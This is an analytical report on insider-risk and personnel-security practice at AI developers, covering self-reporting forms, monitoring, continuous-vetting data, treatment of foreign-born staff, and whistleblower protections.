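A federal judge authorised a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to study Ivins's records, including sealed psychiatric files. Its 2011 report found that he had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). Gustavson's *Risky Business* summarises a later talk by Schouten, a panel member, that gave more detail. Ivins had written question marks next to questions about depression and multiple personality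 disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked him what they meant. His therapists had sent letters that should have caused concern, but officials did not read them because they were long and hard to decipher.

Ivins had therefore neither disclosed his history nor plainly denied it. His employer might have learned more from one phone call about the question marks than from another form. The panel concluded that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record", as quoted in Good Morning America's *Report 2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*. The failure to follow up matters even if someone else sent the letters. Ivins had worked with anthrax for years before he was involuntarily committed to psychiatric care, and the panel found that only this commitment had prevented a mass shooting, according to Lawfare.

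A commentary in The Hospitalist warned that the panel's unflattering portrait of Ivins could persuade readers of his guilt, and noted that most of its behavioural experts were not certified forensic psychiatrists. The panel also knew to focus on Ivins, which makes warning signs seem clearer than they were to the officials who handled his forms among many others.

Most people with a mental illness pose no security risk. Serious harm by staff is so rare that, even if half of those responsible had depression, nearly all employees with depression would be harmless. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that the panel did not try to build a profile of a bioterrorist and that no member believed one exists. Ivins's employer needed to follow up on unclear answers and unread warnings without treating every diagnosis as a danger.

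### Forms and interviews at an AI developer

A developer should mostly leave health off its forms. The law forbids many health questions, and evidence from pilots and soldiers suggests that the answers would be unreliable. The developer can direct staff to a confidential assistance service and ask instead about offers, pressure, debts and lost devices, which bear more directly on security.

Specific questions should work better than a general invitation to declare anything relevant. A company's lawyers would need to check the examples below for each country.

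| Vague question | More specific question | Whom it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have any foreign contacts of concern? | In the past year, has anyone outside the company offered you money, travel or a job and asked about your work? | An engineer who does not think of a friendly investor as a "contact of concern" |
| Are you in financial difficulty? | Do you owe money that you cannot repay on time, or to someone who is pressing you for it? | Someone with gambling debts that no credit report shows |
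| Have you followed all security policies? | Since your last form, have you lost a device or put work files on a personal one, even briefly? | A researcher who copied code to work at the weekend |
| Do you hold any third-party confidential information? | Have you found a former employer's files on your own devices or accounts? | A new hire who never meant to keep them |

Staff could fill in the form alone and discuss it afterwards with someone who does not decide on their access. The confidentiality notice can be two sentences long: "Two people in the security team read your answers. They share them only with people who need to act on them, or where the law requires it." The notice can link to the full rules, so that the company is open about the exceptions without putting a page of warnings above the first question.

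Each question could also have a box marked "I would like to talk about this". A person in Ivins's position would then have a better option than a question mark, and the company would have to contact everyone who ticked the box or left an answer unclear. Speed probably matters, since Warner found in an earlier study that soldiers were more likely to take up care when a professional saw them straight after screening than when they were referred for later, according to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*. A psychiatrist quoted in the same article said that a separate waiting room for mental health reveals why a soldier is there. For the same reason, a company should hold these conversations in ordinary meeting rooms.

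The interviewer's manner helps only up to a point. Many US Air Force flight surgeons wear flight suits and fly regularly, partly so that pilots will trust them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lie to Fly’ Is Part of Pilot Culture*. Yet more than four in ten of the military pilots in Hoffman's sample had withheld information at a screening. Staff will probably tell a likeable security officer who knows the engineers' work more than they would tell a stranger, but they will still consider what she could do to them.

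A developer could estimate how much goes unreported on its forms by copying Warner's method. Suppose 1,200 of its 2,000 employees answer an anonymous survey, and 36 say they received a suspicious offer in the past year. If the rest of the staff are similar, about 60 people received one. If none of the rest received one, the total is 36. With 15 named reports on file, the company would know that employees had reported between a quarter and about two-fifths of these offers. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for small teams, because few people would trust an anonymous form on a company laptop.

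## How monitoring and self-reporting affect each other

A company can learn from an anonymous survey how many suspicious offers go unreported, but not who received them. Monitoring, the recording and analysis of what staff do on company systems and premises, can connect an event to a person but seldom shows why the person acted. A company that combines monitoring with self-reports should learn more than from either alone. But staff who feel watched may trust the company less, and employees who expect the security team to study whatever they disclose may choose not to disclose anything.

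### What each adds to the other

Monitoring makes discovery more likely, so an employee who has broken a rule has more reason to report it before being caught and needs less trust in the company's promise of leniency. This works only if staff know about the monitoring. A company can tell them that it records who opens the model weights and still keep the details of the system secret.

Self-reports also help monitoring by explaining innocent alerts. If a researcher has told the company that she will work from Lisbon for a week, an analyst can match a flagged login from Portugal to her declaration and close the alert within minutes. Without the declaration, he might suspend her account and question her manager, and her colleagues might hear that she is under suspicion. Most employees will never need leniency, but many would like to avoid this, which may be the best reason to give them for declaring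 harmless things.

An analyst should use a declaration to explain only the activity it covers. The researcher's week in Lisbon accounts for the login, but if she also copied files there that her work didn't require, the analyst would still have to ask about them.

### How declarations change the odds

Like screening, monitoring mostly flags innocent people, because serious harm by staff is rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are malicious, and its monitoring flags 90 per cent of the malicious staff and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags about 50 innocent people and four or five malicious ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flags are correct. If analysts can use earlier declarations to clear 80 per cent of the false flags, about 10 innocent people remain flagged and the share of correct flags rises to about 31 per cent.

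Staff can make false declarations, which is a weakness of this approach. The table shows the results if analysts also accept some false explanations from guilty staff.

| Flags that declarations clear | Innocent people still flagged | Guilty people still flagged (average) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 80% of the innocent | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 80% of the innocent, 50% of the guilty | 10 | 2.25 | 18% |
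| 80% of the innocent, 80% of the guilty | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |

In the last row, the share is back to its starting value, and the company catches, on average, fewer than one of its five malicious employees. Declarations help only if true explanations clear flags more often than false ones do, so analysts have to check explanations against something the employee does not control, such as a travel booking or the manager who assigned the work. This check takes little time, and if it exposes a false explanation, that can be evidence too, because an innocent person rarely has a reason to invent a business trip.

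The example also assumes that the company counts flags only once. If its system wrongly flags 1 per cent of staff every month, analysts will get about 600 false flags a year and may start closing them without looking. Even at 31 per cent, about two in three of the people still flagged are innocent. The company should therefore start by asking them questions rather than accusing them, particularly as staff with family abroad may trigger more than their share of alerts.

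### What continuous vetting has found

The US government continuously vets people who hold security clearances. When a record such as an arrest crosses a set threshold, an analyst confirms that it belongs to the right person and checks whether officials have already considered the information, according to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*. An earlier self-report may therefore settle the matter.

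Most alerts that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) received in the 2022 fiscal year concerned matters that people had not reported themselves. Of about 190,000 alerts, about 110,000, or 58 per cent, concerned matters the agency had not known about, ClearanceJobs reports. People had self-reported less than the remaining 42 per cent, because the agency learned of some of those matters from a colleague or manager. Crime and money were the most common subjects of valid alerts.

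The share of unreported matters was lower among contractors' staff in part of the 2021 fiscal year. ClearanceJobsBlog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* gives 8,000 unreported matters out of 19,000 alerts, which is 42 per cent, although the blog says 48 per cent. The figures for the two years cover different groups of people, so they do not show that reporting got worse.

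The figures may include people who were not hiding anything. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* said that people had forgotten to report marriages, foreign travel, arrests and financial claims against them. Others may have been planning to report an arrest the following week. A reminder would probably help these people more than an offer of leniency would.

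Alerts about unreported matters are uncommon for any one person. ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* (2024) reports 54,000 of them in the year up to June, with 4.4 million people enrolled. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* gives a rate of 1.13 new alerts per 100 people for the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. At that rate, a company with 5,000 staff would have to look into about 57 alerts a quarter. Jones notes that an alert means only that someone needs to review new information, and is not a finding against anyone.

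If continuous vetting made people more willing to report, the number of unreported matters should eventually fall. According to Jones, that number rose from roughly 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to a peak of about 125,000 in late 2025, then dropped to about 50,000. The rise may reflect wider enrolment or additional databases, and officials have not explained the drop. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* charts reported and unreported matters separately, which is the right comparison, but gives no exact values. Official clearance data in general also call for caution. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that more than 60 per cent of the data it reviewed were unreliable, though those data covered things such as processing times, not alerts.

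The checks sometimes catch a serious problem early. In a 2021 news report carried by Joint Base San Antonio, an official described someone who lost access but might otherwise have kept it until their next scheduled investigation, five and a half years later. But most alerts are minor. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one recent quarter and rated 92 per cent of them low-risk and 2 per cent high-risk, according to ExecutiveGov.

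An alert that an analyst can't close at once creates more work. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports that DCSA's backlog of investigations to resolve alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. In a GAO survey described in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, 35 per cent of respondents had trouble getting information when they received an alert about an employee. Someone who has already explained the matter saves officials some of this work, which may be one reason officials still ask people to report first. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gave September 2026 as the target date for self-reporting through a new online platform.

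An AI developer could not copy these checks in full, because the law limits what it may ask about arrests and credit. The figures also cover only recorded events. People left many arrests and debts unreported even though a computer was likely to find them. They may be no more likely to report a conversation with a stranger, which leaves no record.

### When nobody passes on what the organisation knows

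Discovering a problem does little good if the person who discovers it doesn't report it. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens in the Defense Department. They took serious events, such as criminal investigations, positive drug tests and arrests, from five official databases. For each event, they searched the department's clearance system for an incident report about the same person, on a related subject and at about the same time.

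Of 64,918 positive drug tests by people with clearance records, only 6,065 (9.3 per cent) led to a matching report within six months. The laboratory sends such results to the person's command, and the rules require commanders to report them. About a third of Army criminal investigations led to a matching report, but that comparison allowed up to two years. Between 65 and 99 per cent of events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and the method of matching.

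The highest figures exaggerate the problem because they come from counting only reports filed within a month under a single heading. Commanders may also have dealt with some cases themselves, which the study could not detect. The study did not measure self-reporting, but it shows that managers often fail to pass on what they know. Dickerhoof and colleagues suspect that many wait for definite proof.

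They suggest sending some of these events to the clearance system automatically. An AI developer could do the same with alerts from its own monitoring, so that a manager who needs an engineer for the next training run cannot quietly ignore one. Self-reports are harder to handle this way, because an employee may stop confiding in her manager if whatever she tells him goes straight into a security file. The company would have to tell staff which matters managers must pass on.

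### When monitoring backfires

In some studies, people who knew they were being monitored broke more rules. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies of employees in the United States. In the first, a survey, monitored staff admitted to more misconduct than unmonitored staff, such as stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the misconduct, since a company with a theft problem has more reason to install monitoring. In the second, an experiment, the researchers told some participants that they were under surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more, which is better evidence that monitoring can cause rule-breaking.

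The researchers think this happens because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave more of the checking to their employer. A company depends on employees' consciences to hear about secrets passed on in conversation. If the researchers are right, a system that catches more file copying could also reduce those reports by weakening employees' sense of responsibility. None of these studies measured self-reporting, so this effect is only a possibility.

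Reviews that combine many studies suggest that monitoring has modest effects on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. In the version published in 2023, monitored workers were somewhat more stressed whatever form the monitoring took, and the researchers found no sign that monitoring improved performance overall. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) drew on 70 samples and found only a weak link between monitoring and harmful conduct at work. Many of the results in both reviews are correlations.

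Some studies are more favourable to monitoring. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call-centre staff who were assessed more often by their employer handled calls better. This too is a correlation, and staff who handle calls well are not necessarily honest.

How managers use the data seems to matter. Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* that when supervisors used monitoring to control people, performance fell and misconduct rose. They contrast these supervisors with others who used the same kind of data to help staff improve.

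Most of this research concerns software that measures how hard people work. An engineer may resent a log of who opened the model weights much less than a program that counts her keystrokes, because she can see what the log protects. A developer could preserve this difference by keeping security logs out of performance reviews and telling staff so. If a manager uses the logs even once to find out who starts work late, staff will have good reason to doubt the company's other promises.

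### Supportive management as a protection

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have argued since the mid-2010s that employers rely too heavily on monitoring and punishment. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) propose adding measures that give staff reasons to act in the employer's interest, an approach later known as positive deterrence. Their work focuses on whether staff are engaged in their jobs, feel supported by the organisation, and are close to their colleagues.

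The idea fits the critical path to insider harm, since help with a debt or a bad manager could relieve some of the stress that leads to harm. Staff who have seen a colleague get such help may also be more willing to ask for it. An employee whom a foreign government is trying to recruit with money may care less about how well the company treats him, but the company may still find it easier to reach him before he agrees to anything if he thinks it would take his side.

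There is little direct evidence. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* reports an analysis of three insider incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. Such a survey can show that organisations with better support have fewer incidents, but not that the support is the reason. Frequent incidents might make an employer harsher, or competent managers might both treat staff well and run good security.

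*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* goes further, claiming that the approach can reduce incidents more than control alone. It argues that an employer that keeps tightening controls will eventually lose its staff's goodwill. That is consistent with Thiel's experiment, but nobody appears to have tested the claim by introducing supportive management in some teams and not others. An AI developer has reason to try it anyway, since fair treatment and help with personal problems are worth having even if they don't improve security.

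In *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018), the same researchers argue that the insider-threat programme, the team that prevents, detects and investigates harm by insiders, can also become "an advocate for the workforce". For example, if several self-reports from one team mention exhaustion, the programme could press for more staff there. Employees might then see it as more than a team that looks for suspects. But they will be slow to do so if the person who offers help also opens investigations.

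### Why colleagues seldom report one another

Coworkers often notice trouble before any system detects it, but they rarely report it. For *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, Wood, Crawford and Lang spoke to security and personnel managers in 20 US government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. People were willing to report a clear breach of security, but they agonised over whether to report behaviour such as heavy drinking, because they did not see how it related to protecting secrets. They were also confused about what the rules required.

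In later work at PERSEREC, the same Defense Department research centre, Dickerhoof and colleagues give other reasons for not reporting: friendship with the person, loyalty to the group, and a lifelong lesson not to tell tales. Observers can also misread what they see, and HSToday notes that this happens more often when the facts are ambiguous or come second-hand. Some reluctance to report is healthy, because a company that received a report about every odd remark would have many more false alarms to clear.

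PERSEREC responded with a short list of serious behaviours that call for little or no judgement. ODNI recommends the list to agencies on its *Personnel Security* page. An AI developer's list might include asking colleagues for files unrelated to one's work, or trying to take a recording device into a restricted room. Experts PERSEREC interviewed for a 2019 study of supervisors also recommended clearer rules, training built around realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers.

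For matters not on the list, a colleague could encourage the person to come forward. Suppose an engineer learns that a friend on his team owes a large sum and is avoiding calls from a lender. Reporting the friend would feel like a betrayal, but saying nothing would leave him vulnerable to bribery. The company could tell staff in this position that they may give the friend the help service's details and let him decide whether to come forward. It should not allow this when someone is already passing on secrets, because a warning from a friend could give him time to destroy evidence.

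To overcome reluctance to report colleagues, *Clearance Holders' Reporting Responsibilities* describes the aim of reporting as helping employees before they get into serious trouble. Staff will believe this only if they have seen people get help without becoming suspects.

### A rule that separates help from investigation

The US military lets victims of sexual assault choose between two kinds of report, as Dickerhoof and colleagues explain. A restricted report stays confidential within the support programme, while an unrestricted one goes to the command and starts an investigation. Victims know beforehand what each will lead to. An employee who reports himself is in a different position, since he may have done something wrong and the company may be the victim. The company could still tell him the consequences before he speaks. To offer this, it would have to settle at least the following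 points.

| Point to settle | A possible term |
|---|---|
| Who can see a request for help | Only the help service; the security team cannot search its records |
| What ends confidentiality | A short published list: danger to life, company secrets already taken or about to be, a legal duty to disclose |
| Who decides that an exception applies | A named person outside the security team, who hears the employee first if there is time |
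| Effect on monitoring | A request for help does not lead to closer monitoring or raise a risk score |
| Investigations already under way | They continue, using evidence that did not come from the help service |
| Limits on access | Only with the employee's consent or under a listed exception, with a written reason and a review date |
| Enforcement | An outside reviewer checks who has opened the records, and the company disciplines anyone who misuses them |

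The term on monitoring is the hardest for a security team to accept. Suppose the engineer with gambling debts has asked for help, and a month later the system flags an unusual download from his account. An analyst who knew about the debts would take the download more seriously. Under this rule she doesn't know and might close the alert too soon. The case of Bruce Ivins, whose therapists' warnings went unread, shows that keeping such information from the people who control access can be dangerous.

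But if the analyst could see the debts, fewer people would ask for help, and the company wouldn't learn about the debts or the offers that sometimes follow them. The company can reduce the danger in other ways. Analysts could thoroughly investigate every download of that kind, whoever made it. With the engineer's consent, the help service could also move him to other work for a few weeks without giving a reason, much as staff in nuclear reliability programmes step aside for routine medical treatment.

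The company would also need to keep requests for help separate from the declarations that explain alerts. Analysts need to know about travel, new devices and outside work, but seldom about debts or illness. A register could hold the declarations, and the help service could keep its own records. When an alert comes in, the analyst could look up whether a declaration covers that login on that date, and see the details only if she needs to check them. The company could then tell employees, at the start of every form and conversation, which of the two records their information will go into.

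## Trust among foreign-born staff and internal critics

Rules about who may see a request for help work only if staff believe the company will follow them. Foreign-born employees have particular reason to doubt this, because the US government has restricted access to AI models by nationality and has prosecuted scientists for leaving foreign ties off a form. Employees who criticise their company's safety or security may fear that it will search their earlier disclosures for a reason to dismiss them. Some employees have both worries. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses his job generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

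The same promise can therefore persuade one employee and not another. If a mistake has a 40 per cent chance of being discovered, an amnesty should persuade only employees who are more than 60 per cent sure that the company will honour it. An employee who is 80 per cent sure will come forward, but one who is only 50 per cent sure will not, even if both made the same mistake and the company would have treated them identically. If foreign-born staff trust the company less, they will disclose less, and the company may wrongly conclude that they have less to report.

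### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department did not explain the security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of what the company considered a minor way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the government had not followed a transparent and fair process.

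No public information links the order to the conduct of Anthropic's foreign employees. A Canadian researcher who had declared every trip and contact was in the same position as a foreign colleague who had declared nothing. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but Anthropic's statement refers to "any foreign national", so even staff with green cards might have wondered whether the order covered them.

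The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but only for those two models. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US developers from the most advanced models but left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected. In August, a group of senators wrote that the administration's actions on model access had "raised serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect", according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

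A company cannot prevent another such order, but it can decide in advance how to treat the staff affected. It could promise to keep paying them, find them other work, and restore their access as soon as the order ends. It should also tell their colleagues that the government ordered the change. Otherwise, they may assume that anyone who suddenly loses access has confessed to something, which would make future self-reports more embarrassing.

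### The senators' letter and the security case

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) describes their focus as access by insiders, not just hacking. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them can access model weights, and which roles, if any, are closed to them.

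In *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the senators relied on a 2025 report that they said had found that China's Ministry of State Security "targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of national policy". They also said that people with family or financial ties to mainland China are particularly exposed to intimidation, and that model weights are an especially valuable target.

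The senators' main example was Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose espionage convictions the judge threw out in August. In October, seven weeks after that ruling, Senator Banks warned the Pentagon that insider threats at AI companies were "becoming a direct risk to military operations". He again cited Ding's conviction on espionage charges, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The ruling weakens the example, but the senators' argument about pressure on relatives does not depend on Ding's case.

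Their question about nationality fits that argument poorly. A naturalised US citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen with no close family in China, but a count of Chinese nationals would include only the Chinese citizen. None of the nine questions was about how companies treat employees who report pressure from China, although such reports may be the best warning a company gets.

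### The case against profiling

Critics of this approach point to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. The American Civil Liberties Union said the initiative "encouraged racial profiling and discrimination", and Asian Americans Advancing Justice said it "scapegoated and targeted" Asian Americans (both quoted in Heritage Foundation, 2022).

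Eric Lander, then head of the White House science office, accepted that China and other governments were trying to acquire US technology illicitly. But in his foreword to the National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (2022), he warned that policies that drove away foreign talent or fuelled xenophobia would do "more damage to ourselves than any competitor or adversary could". AI developers depend heavily on foreign talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

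The senators could be right about the threat and their critics right about the remedy. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with close family in China and 4,000 without, and in a given year a foreign government pressures ten of the first group and two of the second. The risk is then 20 times as high in the first group, yet 99 per cent of its members face no pressure. That group also includes ten of the twelve people whose reports the company most needs, and the company may lose those reports if it treats all 1,000 as suspects. A company therefore gains more from a group's trust when there is more reason to think that foreign governments target that group.

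This argument still allows some precautions. If an employee would face serious pressure and could do great harm alone, the company may reasonably want a second person to approve her work on the weights. Requiring this of everyone in the role would be fairer and would also cover the two people in the other group. Screening for substantive contacts instead of nationality, as some export rules allow, has similar advantages.

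### Prosecutions over undisclosed ties

The China Initiative is the closest precedent for what an AI developer might ask of foreign-born staff, because many of its cases against academics accused them of hiding links with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites press reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and two dozen were charged.

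Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at home in front of his wife and daughter in January 2021, according to AAJA Voices. The university closed his laboratory, and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge. Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Trump's targeting of Chinese academics likely will not last after DOJ review* reports that several other cases against researchers also collapsed.

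The Justice Department retired the name "China Initiative" in February 2022. According to FABBS's *Justice Department Updates Research Security Policy* (2022), the department said it had heard concerns that the programme "fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias", and it planned to use civil penalties more often against researchers who fail to disclose foreign funding. Scientists still had to disclose their foreign ties, but the likely penalty for an omission had fallen for some of them.

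The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, spent six years investigating grant holders' unreported foreign ties. Its director later acknowledged that Asian researchers "may feel targeted and alienated", as quoted in *Pandora's Box*. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scholars who had previously worked with China published less in the life sciences after the investigations began. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and two had gone without NIH funding for several years.

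An employee could conclude from this history that it is best to disclose everything from the start, since the government punished omissions. But an employee could also draw the opposite lesson and avoid forms where possible, because a forgotten title or an unclear question can lead to an arrest. Someone who already left something out has the hardest choice, because correcting the form also proves that the first version was wrong.

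### What Chinese-American scientists told a survey

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the 445 who said they intended to avoid applying for federal grants, 84 per cent cited fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures as a reason.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
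| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wished to avoid federal grants (among those who had held one) | 45% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |

The last row suggests that fear was widespread among people who wished the country well. An AI developer that treated reluctance to fill in forms as a sign of disloyalty would misjudge many people like them.

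The survey did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm. They carried it out for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and frightened scientists may have been more eager to answer. Two earlier surveys gave similar results but may have had the same problem. The published results include no comparison with other immigrant scientists and no answers from before 2018, so they cannot show how much of the fear the initiative caused. Respondents who felt unsafe cited anti-Asian violence (65 per cent) almost as often as government investigations (67 per cent).

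The survey's main limitation is that it asked about feelings and intentions, so it does not show that anyone left the country, gave up a grant or disclosed less. Xie and colleagues also traced scientists with Chinese surnames who moved from US to Chinese institutions. In engineering and computer science, the number who moved rose from 110 in 2015 to 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. Departures were already rising quickly before the initiative, and better jobs in China could explain much of the later increase, though the initiative may have added to it.

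Like professors who apply for public money, an AI developer's staff probably fear making a mistake on a form, even though they answer to an employer that can suspend their access but cannot arrest them. The fear is more likely if the company may pass the form to the government.

### The amnesty that divided scientists and senators

In January 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department was considering an amnesty for academics who disclosed past foreign funding, and that officials had circulated a draft. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB, 2021) supported the idea because it would let scientists correct honest mistakes.

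That spring, eight Republican senators, including Grassley, urged the attorney general to drop the proposed amnesty. In their letter, which appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Rubio & Colleagues Oppose Proposed DOJ Amnesty Program for Researchers*, they described the plan as "rewarding individuals who broke federal law to steal U.S. taxpayer-funded research". They also worried about its effect on ongoing prosecutions and complained that the department had not consulted Congress. They mentioned the charges against Chen, which prosecutors dropped the following January. The department does not appear to have launched the amnesty.

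The scientists' society was thinking of a professor who forgot to declare an honorary title, while the senators were thinking of one who secretly took a salary from a Chinese programme. An AI developer could plan for both by offering a full amnesty for late declarations of unpaid posts, family contacts and small fees, but only partial credit for late declarations of work that involved company secrets. Staff would need examples of each, because people who cannot tell which treatment they would get will probably put off declaring.

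### How funding agencies treat a corrected form

Researchers got a weaker assurance than an amnesty. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, required federal agencies to standardise what grant applicants disclose and to penalise violations. A year later, the National Science and Technology Council told agencies that they must provide simple ways to correct a form before and after an award, and should "strongly encourage self-disclosure". It also told them to consider whether and when a researcher came forward when deciding on administrative penalties.

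The guidance does not specify how much credit agencies should give. Agencies may still refer a case to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, and they may share their suspicions with other funders before deciding whether anyone broke a rule. A professor who corrects an old form therefore has more reason than before to hope for leniency, but still can't be confident of it.

Some parts of the guidance would suit an AI developer well. Agencies generally have to give someone the specific reason for a penalty, and a chance to contest it, before they impose it. They should also publicise cases in which self-disclosure helped, which would reassure a hesitant researcher more than another general promise. The guidance also lists things that researchers usually need not report, such as gifts with no conditions attached and support that has ended. A company could likewise tell staff that they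 need not report ordinary phone calls to relatives, which would leave careful employees with fewer mistakes to fear.

Agencies must apply the rules without stigmatising ethnic minorities. But the guidance does not require them to publish outcomes by ethnic group, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether agencies comply.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Critics inside a company have a different reason to hesitate, since they may fear dismissal. A dispute at OpenAI illustrates this. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024.

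According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said that colleagues and some leaders at first found his security memo helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. Several months later, OpenAI dismissed him for sharing another document with outside researchers. The company said a line in that document about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028 was sensitive. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed anything sensitive, that the timeline was already public, and that such sharing was normal at the time. He said the company told him the security memo was why he was dismissed and not just warned.

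OpenAI disputes this. It did not respond to Transformer, but a spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure. She also said the company had dealt with the hack and told its board about it before he joined. That seems to conflict with his chronology, unless the two were describing different incidents. Nobody has published documents that would settle the matter.

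Aschenbrenner's case is only indirect evidence about self-reports, because he was raising a concern rather than reporting himself. He also said that, before his dismissal, a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board briefly removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. If that is accurate, an inquiry into one document had expanded to cover his opinions and allegiances. Employees who hear this may wonder whether an inquiry into them would also cover personal risks they had already disclosed, such as debt.

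### Security warnings that staff say went unheeded

Late in 2026 Reuters reported that other employees had been warning OpenAI about security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. In the version NDTV carried, five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

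One complaint was that most of OpenAI's code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Another was that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and does not store model weights in the shared one. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for these warnings. But it suggests that some staff thought speaking up achieved little.

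That belief could discourage self-reports too. Suppose an engineer opens a file he had no reason to read, copies part of it and later regrets it. If colleagues have complained for years that the file was open to everyone, he may expect managers to blame him for a weakness they left in place. A company could reduce this fear by recording, with every self-report, which of its own failures made the breach easier, and by telling the employee what it has done about them.

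### When an old disclosure meets a new concern

Suppose a safety researcher tells the security team in March that she owes $40,000, and the company lets her keep her access. In September she tells the board that a new model is unsafe. In October the company takes her off the project and cites the debt. She suspects retaliation, but her own report gives the company a plausible reason. No public record shows an AI developer using a self-report this way, but the possibility alone may deter potential critics from disclosing debts, or deter staff with debts from raising safety concerns.

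California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) offers her some protection. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who is also covered by the act and has authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

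The retaliation rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher probably qualifies, but an engineer on a consumer product may not. The act requires large developers to follow their published commitments on protecting model weights, so a memo like Aschenbrenner's might be protected today if its author had such a role and reasonably believed that the company was breaking those commitments. The act would not protect him for sending documents to outside researchers.

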